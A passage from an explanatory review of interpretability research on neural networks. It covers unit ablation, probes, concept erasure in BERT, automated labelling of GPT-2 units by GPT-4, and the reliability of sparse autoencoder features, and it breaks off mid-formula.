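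Different networks can also converge on patterns that people don't use. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a 50-layer ResNet. The ResNet's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

Freiesleben takes the middle position that networks learn both human and non-human concepts. He argues that networks learn useful concepts of some kind because parts of a trained network often work well on a new task, which they wouldn't if the network had learned only quirks of its first dataset. As evidence for human concepts, he cites Kim and colleagues (2018), who use example images to find a concept's direction in a layer, then check whether moving activations along it changes the predictions. They found that a classifier relies on colours such as red to recognise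 fire engines. His evidence for non-human concepts comes mainly from Ilyas and colleagues.

This is the best-supported of the positions, partly because it is the most limited. It includes no estimate of how large each share is. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts people don't use probably outnumber those they do, but nobody has counted them. Counting would be hard with current methods, because most start from human words or examples. He points out that Kim and colleagues' method can't search for a non-human concept, since someone would have to supply examples of it. Barez and colleagues call the study of concepts that are important for a network but don't fit human categories "underexplored".

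A unit or feature without a label doesn't necessarily track a non-human concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that many of the features found by sparse autoencoders are hard to interpret or don't fit human categories. Some may be non-human concepts, but others could be mixtures, flaws in the autoencoder, or regular patterns that nobody has described in the right terms.

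Some interpretability researchers doubt that a complete list of nameable features is the right goal. A long list can hide a simple structure. If a network represents 20 materials and 30 kinds of furniture separately, 50 names describe it. A list with an entry for each combination, such as "oak table", needs 600 accurate names and leaves out the rule that produces them. Some quantities in a network make sense only as steps in a procedure. The carry in column addition has a name because people add that way, but a network may use intermediate steps that no human method uses. A network's behavior could also fit a rule that no unit or combination of units represents.

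Researchers do not know how often this happens in large networks, and many familiar concepts clearly have an identifiable place in them. The objection applies most strongly to the hope that listing every feature would amount to understanding the network. Barez and colleagues raise the related difficulty that several descriptions at different levels can fit the same behaviour, and the choice between them depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. In the modular-addition network, "frequency 14" accurately describes 44 units, but someone who had only that label would not know that the network adds.

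## Whether the network uses a labelled unit as its label says

Nanda and colleagues had evidence that their network used its key frequencies, because the error rose when they removed them. Match scores provide no such evidence, because they measure only coactivation, the first of Freiesleben's two conditions.

Some labelling methods intervene on the input rather than on the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to edit a steam train out of a picture, and the activation of the unit they had labelled "steam train" fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the label describes what activates the unit, but finding out what the unit does for the network still requires ablation.

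### Removing a unit

The basic measurement dates from the late 1980s, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. In one example, a small network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input was enough to get every answer right, but training also gave the second a sizeable weight (1.23, against 3.15 for the first). Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others made almost no difference. The second input was therefore less important than its correlation, or even its weight, suggested.

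The result of an ablation depends partly on the value that replaces the activation. Zero is a common choice, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that it can cause disruptions that don't occur in normal operation. For example, a unit whose activation is 5 on every input carries no information, yet setting it to zero shifts every total it feeds into. Fixing a unit at its average activation avoids this, but Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that averages did more damage than zeros in image networks. This is probably because many units are at zero on most images and so rarely take their average value.

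A unit's estimated relevance also depends on how error is measured. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to turn its output on when inputs A and B were both on (the rule), and also when all four inputs were off (the exception). One hidden unit handled the rule and another handled the exception. When they measured error as the plain difference between actual and correct outputs, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. When they used squared differences, the exception unit's relevance was slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029.

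Redundancy is harder to deal with because removing one unit at a time can miss a role that several units share, as with the two identical AND units in the exclusive-or network. Removing the whole group would reveal the role, but researchers don't usually know which units to group. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 10³⁵ sets of 20, and Sajjad and colleagues note that testing every combination is computationally intractable. Ghorbani and Zou's Neuron Shapley, which *Unboxing the Black Box* describes, estimates a unit's average contribution across different sets of other units. It would give each of the two identical AND units half the credit, though neither gets any when they are removed one at a time.

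The rest of the network can also compensate for a missing part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this for attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words. When researchers remove a head, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. Ablation can also exaggerate a part's role. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once because the sudden silence also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, but birds with permanent damage there recover.

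### Selective units and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. They tested a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they found the class that activates it most and calculated its mean-activation selectivity, which is its mean activation inside that class minus its mean activation outside it, divided by the sum of the two. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images.

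In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units mattered less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. The team also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. The team concluded that interpreting networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

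That conclusion doesn't necessarily extend to units with concept labels. A wheel detector is active for buses, cars and bicycles, so its class selectivity is low, and Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for features of this kind. Gale and colleagues found the class selectivity score misleading, although Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes.

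### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing a unit affects accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, unit 115 of the highest convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. The overall drop equals a net loss of about 73 points summed over the 365 classes, and these two classes account for roughly half of it. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. A loss of that size in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

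This largely explains the earlier result. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that removing more selective units caused larger losses in the class each unit affected most. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all.

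The largest of 365 class losses would look large for some units even by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on random mixtures of units, and removing a mixture caused smaller maximum losses than removing a unit. They also used three trained copies of AlexNet to train a simple classifier to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most, given the unit's IoU with each Broden concept. On two other copies, it predicted the right class for 38.7% of units. With 365 classes to choose from, this is good evidence that match scores contain information about how the network uses a unit.

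Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. He says that removing a unit lowers accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, with 50% as an extreme case, and expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. The losses from removing single units are mostly modest, although removing any one of more than half the units in AlexNet's highest convolutional layer lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 percentage points. His prediction about the 37 units is doubtful, because removing several units at once can reveal effects that redundancy masks when only one is removed. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal did most damage to a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, whereas removing randomly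 chosen units had a negligible effect.

### Removing sets of units

Bau and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For a given class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one harmed recognition of that class in training images, then measured the effect of removing sets of units on new images. For ski resorts, the four most important units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree.

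| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to chance, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points. The network therefore relies on a small part of this layer for any one class.

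Bau and colleagues chose these units because removing them harmed the network's performance, and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow, mountains, houses and trees all make sense for a ski resort, but people can find a reason for many combinations of labels. Their experiments with an image generator, which turns random numbers into pictures of churches, are a more direct test because they chose those units by label. In one layer, they ranked the units by how well the regions where each unit was active matched trees in the finished pictures.

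Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Forcing 20 door units to be highly active added doors to buildings, often in place of a window, but almost never added them to trees or the sky. These sets of units clearly have something like the role their labels suggest, but they aren't solely responsible for trees and doors, since nearly half the tree pixels remained and the surroundings determined whether a door appeared.

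### Networks trained to have fewer selective units

Ablation tests a finished network that developed with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They minimised

classification error − α × (mean class selectivity of the hidden units)

so that a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up.

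| Network and training images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| 18-layer ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| 20-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5-fold | No effect |
| 20-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Fell by 0.5 points |
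| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | Fell by about 1 point |

Raising selectivity did harm at every strength tested. With a strong push, the 18-layer ResNet's accuracy fell to about 25%.

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity stayed about the same. Class information near the output was therefore still available but no longer concentrated in single units.

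These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Bau. The bed unit matters in the AlexNet that has it, although a different network might recognise bedrooms without one, just as one exclusive-or network needs its OR and AND units while another works without them. Leavitt and Morcos's results are evidence against the idea that good image classifiers need class-selective units, but they don't show that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has.

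Studies of class selectivity also provide little evidence about units for concepts such as snow, which many classes share. Bau and colleagues found that the units important for many classes matched named concepts best, and such units may well have low class selectivity.

### What a layer probe can read

If networks can spread a concept over many units, an alternative to labelling units is a layer probe, which reads the whole layer at once. Like a match score, a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept, because the probe can read it from units that have no effect on the output.

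A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the assignments are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

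A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's high score on real parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn random tags almost as well. On a task of predicting which word depends on which, the same type of probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

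Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes with a large gap between the two scores. Comparing the gaps can also change conclusions about layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because its activations make individual words easier to recognise.

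*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this control because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its random tag never changes, so the control task rewards pure memorisation in a way that real language doesn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. A control task can show how much of the score comes from the probe, but not whether the language model uses the information.

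### Erasing a concept from a layer

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by erasing a concept from BERT's final hidden layer:

1. Train a linear probe to read the concept from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a probe does no better than always giving the most common label.
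4. Let BERT predict words from the altered activations, and compare its accuracy with the result of removing the same number of random directions.

Without any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the experiment left the target word visible in the input.

| Concept | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common label | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
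|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries accurately, yet erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from erasure, though six cases are too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

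BERT seems to make slight use of information about phrase ends even in its final layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's own training, erasing this information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal, the control, lowered it only to 57.3%.

The large effects needed a bigger correction. To erase grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer. That left so little of the layer that random removal did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with two more precise methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction that runs from the average activations of words without the label to those of words with it. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe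 could read. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each erasure, with the random control in brackets.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, repeated | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

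With the original method, random removal lowered accuracy more than erasing the concept did in two of the three cases. Random removal barely lowered it with the newer methods, but erasing the concept still did. BERT's word predictions therefore depend on grammatical information, but erasing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to repeat the tests on names and phrase boundaries.

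### Causal tests of 2026

Ablations of single units in language models had given conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos cite Dalvi and colleagues (2019), who found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing other units, and Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), who found no clear effect from removing a well-known "sentiment neuron".

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) illustrates how redundancy could produce such conflicts. Its language model has units designed to compute logical combinations, and one of them separates function words such as "the" from content words. Removing this unit changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information), a negligible amount. The paper explains that training spreads the distinction over many units, so no single one is necessary. It recommends removing the feature's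 direction instead, which deletes the feature from all of them at once. On this account, the unit's activity reliably indicates that a feature the model uses is present, even though the model works without that unit. Finding no effect from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, and the same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' interventions on language-model units.

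*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) looks for groups of units that tend to be active together in a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. These groups correlate more closely with particular classes in later layers, but in the deeper half of the network, removing the groups associated with a class hurt other classes more than that one. The AlexNet finding that a unit's match scores helped predict which class its removal would hurt may therefore not hold in the later layers of vision transformers.

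Removing a unit can have a large effect on the class its label suggests without showing what the unit does. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a component affects the output, from causal role, meaning the operation it performs. They recommend deriving predictions from each possible role, including which outputs should stay the same. For example, VGG-16's snow unit might detect snow or just large white areas, and removing it would lower accuracy on ski resorts in either case. If removing it also lowered accuracy on salt flats and white-walled rooms, "snow" would be the wrong label.

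## Automated labels and learned features

To address the problems with labelling units, some researchers have a language model write and check the labels, so that nobody has to list concepts in advance. Others label patterns of activity across a whole layer instead of individual units.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label 307,200 hidden units in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the steps for each unit:

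1. Explain: run GPT-2 on 50,000 text excerpts and show GPT-4 the 20 that activate the unit most, with the activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the unit responds to.
2. Simulate: give GPT-4 the explanation and some text, without the real activations. It predicts the unit's activation on each token.
3. Score: calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

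A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the unit's activations, and 0 means no relation. Suppose a unit's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 5, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0 because its explanation covers only the third token. The score is 0.58. The team also tried replacing the unit's activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much GPT-2's output changed. This took a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation score, which agreed reasonably well with the replacement test.

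OpenAI said in its announcement that the "vast majority" of the labels scored poorly, but that over 1,000 units had labels scoring at least 0.8. A later count put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of all units, and OpenAI described most of these as not very interesting. Scores fell in later layers. They also fell steeply when the team labelled larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. The average in layer 10 was only 0.147, even though half of the text used to score each unit came from its strongest activations.

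Low scores could result from poor explanations by GPT-4 or from units that have no short label. GPT-4 is partly responsible, since its explanations were worse than those people wrote, and larger explainer models slowly improved the scores. But such procedures can work well when a short label exists. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test by Singh and colleagues (2023) on artificial text functions, each built to respond to text that fits a known description, such as "contains sarcasm". A similar procedure recovered 88% of the descriptions, and about 67% when the functions were noisy or the available text was restricted.

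Bills and colleagues' own results also suggest that the units themselves are hard to label. They searched layer 10 for mixtures of units that GPT-4 could explain well, starting with a random mixture, then repeatedly explaining it and adjusting its weights to raise the score. The resulting mixtures averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the single units. The search was designed to maximise the score, which partly accounts for the high scores, but GPT-4 still explained these mixtures far better than it explained most single units in the same layer.

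### The most confident labels, tested

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 300 units from those with a score of at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the unit's activation is above zero for text that fits the explanation and for no other text. To test these claims, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fit. They also searched a large text collection for others that activated the unit, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fit too. They checked the sentences by hand.

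On average, recall was 64% and precision was 50%. (The paper uses these two terms the other way round.) For example, a unit explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The zero threshold may seem harsh, because OpenAI claimed only that these explanations account for most of a unit's strongest activity. A higher threshold might well raise precision but could only lower recall.

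Such labels can score above 0.8 because the scoring used only ten excerpts per unit, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the scoring would almost never reveal the mistake. EleutherAI, a research group that builds labelling software, also criticizes random counterexamples for this reason and expects the problem to grow as the things being labelled become more specific.

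Huang and colleagues also tested whether several units together fit an explanation better than one. They trained a small probe to combine either the units whose explanations were closest in meaning or random units from the same layer.

| Units read by the probe | F1 with matching explanations | F1 with random units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

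Sixteen random units were nearly as good as sixteen units labeled with the concept. Information about the concept is evidently spread widely across the layer, and the labels identify only a small part of it.

The second half of the study tested whether the model uses the information a unit is said to carry. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers ran this prompt but replaced one unit's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the unit carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places, and found no unit for which replacing the activation changed the answer as expected.

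Redundancy could explain that, so they also replaced groups of units. Groups chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random groups, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Groups of the same size, made up of units whose activity correlated with the relevant words in the test, had far more effect than either. In the first layer, the 20% of units with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. Redundancy can't explain this gap, since it would affect both kinds of group, so the explanations were a poor guide to which units mattered.

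### Automated labelling in 2025 and 2026

Labeling has become much cheaper. The pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* prompts a language model to explain a unit or feature from 40 excerpts. A second prompt tests whether the explanation is enough to separate text that activates the unit or feature from text that doesn't. Explaining a million features this way costs about $200. The labels still depend heavily on which excerpts are used. Labels based only on the strongest activations tend to be too narrow, while labels based on the whole range can be too vague to mean much.

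Some features are also easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Raising the activation of one feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model write words about reputation, although the text that activated the feature had no simple description. A labeling method that uses only inputs would probably give this feature a poor label.

For ordinary units, the labels remain weak. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had GPT-4o mini describe 100 random units in each of several small language models, then use each description to judge which of 20 new excerpts activated the unit, as half of them did. In three conventional networks of different widths, its accuracy was 56.5%, 60.5% and 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o mini is small and now old, and a stronger model might do better.

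Ambiguous wording is another weakness, and a better labeller wouldn't automatically fix it. Huang and colleagues point to the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the unit also responds to question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 contain the even vaguer phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might work better than English for writing explanations.

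### Sparse autoencoders

The other repair starts from the idea of superposition. If a layer stores its features as overlapping directions, the thing to label is a direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find these directions by rewriting a layer's activations *h* as a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilding *h* from *z*:

*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*), *h*′ = *Dz* + *c*

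Each column of *D* is the direction of one learned feature and has length 1. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise

‖*h* − *h*′‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its strength.

The earlier layer of four units and six concepts shows why the penalty can help. A dog switches on units 1 and 2, so *h* = (1, 1, 0, 0). A list with one feature per unit needs two features to rebuild this exactly, each with an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A list with one feature per concept needs only the "dog" feature, whose direction is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Its activation is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The other five concepts give the same saving, so training favours six features that match the concepts over four that match the units.

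The penalty also makes active features too weak. For the dog, the sum of the two terms is smallest at an activation of √2 − λ/2 rather than √2. Many newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest activations (TopK), with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

Real autoencoders are much larger. One for a layer of Llama 3 8B has about 131,000 features. The features have no names, so a language model labels them with the same explain-and-score procedures used for units. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses that training rewards only reconstruction from a few active features, so it would be just as successful if nobody could understand them.

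### Evidence that learned features are easier to name

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that automated labels scored consistently higher for learned features than for several baselines, most clearly in early layers. The learned features also scored higher when the scoring used only random text instead of a mix of random text and top excerpts, though all the scores were then much lower. In the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer in a transformer, single units were no easier to explain than random directions.

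Later scores for learned features are also higher than those for ordinary units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled all the features of two autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model. The labels scored 0.72 on average at picking out text that activates each feature, and a quarter scored above 0.8. Scores from different networks and labellers aren't strictly comparable, but those for learned features are consistently higher.

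A learned feature can therefore have a better label than a unit. That doesn't settle whether it is the right thing to label.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement. The feature could instead split into ones that respond to particular words regardless of their meaning. The number of features, and so of labels, depends on the size of the autoencoder as well as on the network.

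Absorption is harder to notice. A feature for words that start with S may fail to respond to "short" because a separate "short" feature is active instead. The same penalty that helped in the dog example can cause this. Suppose the activations for "short" contain two perpendicular parts of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. With a feature for each part, the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature points along their sum, it can reconstruct both parts by itself, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", so its label has perfect precision but misses some of the words it should cover.

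Some features are never active. Barez and colleagues report that these "dead" features can make up 10% to 50% of a badly tuned autoencoder. The count also depends on the test text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 15% of the features in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens cut into short excerpts. The share fell to 5% with longer excerpts like those used in training.

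### Different features from one run to the next

Autoencoders trained on the same network often learn different features, which is evidence against the idea that they find the features the network really uses. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions were close (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical). The autoencoders shared 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B and 42% for Pythia 160M. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in no other run.

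Features found in more runs tended to have better labels. But one feature, labelled as abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, had a score of 0.865 and no close counterpart in the other run, so a good label doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. Overlap between runs also fell as the autoencoders grew, and older designs with a penalty were more consistent than TopK ones.

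Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the best defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the runs or almost none. Removing unstable features, which reappeared in 5% of runs or fewer, did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features also tended to have shallower labels, with 38.9% of their explanations mentioning a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

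Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the layer in every run, so they weren't just noise. The individual features probably differed between runs because many sets of directions can describe such a region equally well, and each run may settle on a different set. On a flat map, for example, you can describe any position using north and east, or using north-east and south-east.

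This largely restores the case for using autoencoders to describe a layer. The labels of the unstable features are still in doubt, because a different run would have produced different features. The 75% may also not carry over to larger models, since GPT-2 is small and these autoencoders had 16,384 features, an eighth as many as the one for Llama.

### Good labels from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases, the automated labels for the learned features scored similarly for the trained models and the random copies. The scores dropped to about chance only in a control where each word received a new random input every time it appeared.

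Features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect from more abstract concepts. As in the random BERT model, information about the words passes through the random networks. A label such as "the word 'bank'" is easy to write and check, and its score doesn't depend on whether it describes anything interesting.

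Heap and colleagues' result doesn't prove that autoencoders learn nothing. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variation in these data. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200.

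The team then used Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions, or whose rules for becoming active, stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

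These results count against the tests, but one of the "random" baselines was not fully random. It let each direction drift until its cosine similarity with its starting value was 0.8. A direction can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was originally unrelated to, whereas two random directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Directions in this baseline could therefore still learn a lot. The comparison shows that a high score doesn't require carefully learned directions, but it doesn't show that arbitrary directions would score highly.

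Korznikov and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Smith and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods trained on labelled examples, such as layer probes, may be more reliable for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

### What defenders still claim

The strongest evidence for learned features comes from interventions. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

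These features came from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a component's output from its input. The effect appeared in the original model's answer, so the label passed a test that researchers never run on most unit labels. But the partly random autoencoders described above changed answers as well as trained ones did. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction affects the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the one correct list of features.

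A harder test is to replace all of a model's feed-forward outputs with transcoder reconstructions. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers did this to an 18-layer model, its top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts, so the features leave out a good deal of what the network does.

Claims about learned features have become more modest as a result. Paulo and Belrose call the features a useful way to divide up a layer, rather than a complete list of what the network uses, and Barez and colleagues say much the same. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and reports work on a new version.

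*Sparse Transformer* instead makes the network itself sparse, so that its own units are the features. Each layer keeps only its largest activations during training. GPT-4o mini's descriptions of these units were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in a conventional network that predicted text equally well. The sparse network had to be eight times as wide to predict text as well as the conventional one. It also has to be trained this way from the start, so the method cannot be applied to an existing network.

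### Models that describe activations in words

The newest methods skip the list of features and have a language model describe a layer's activations directly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes several approaches. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activations back into the model and prompt it to describe them, without extra training. LatentQA and activation oracles train a model on questions about activations whose answers are known. Natural language autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, as sparse autoencoders are, so they don't need known answers.

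Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model receives the activations of a layer at one position in the text and writes a few short paragraphs about them. A second copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training improves both copies by reducing the squared error between the original and the rebuilt version. The measure of success is

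1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean)

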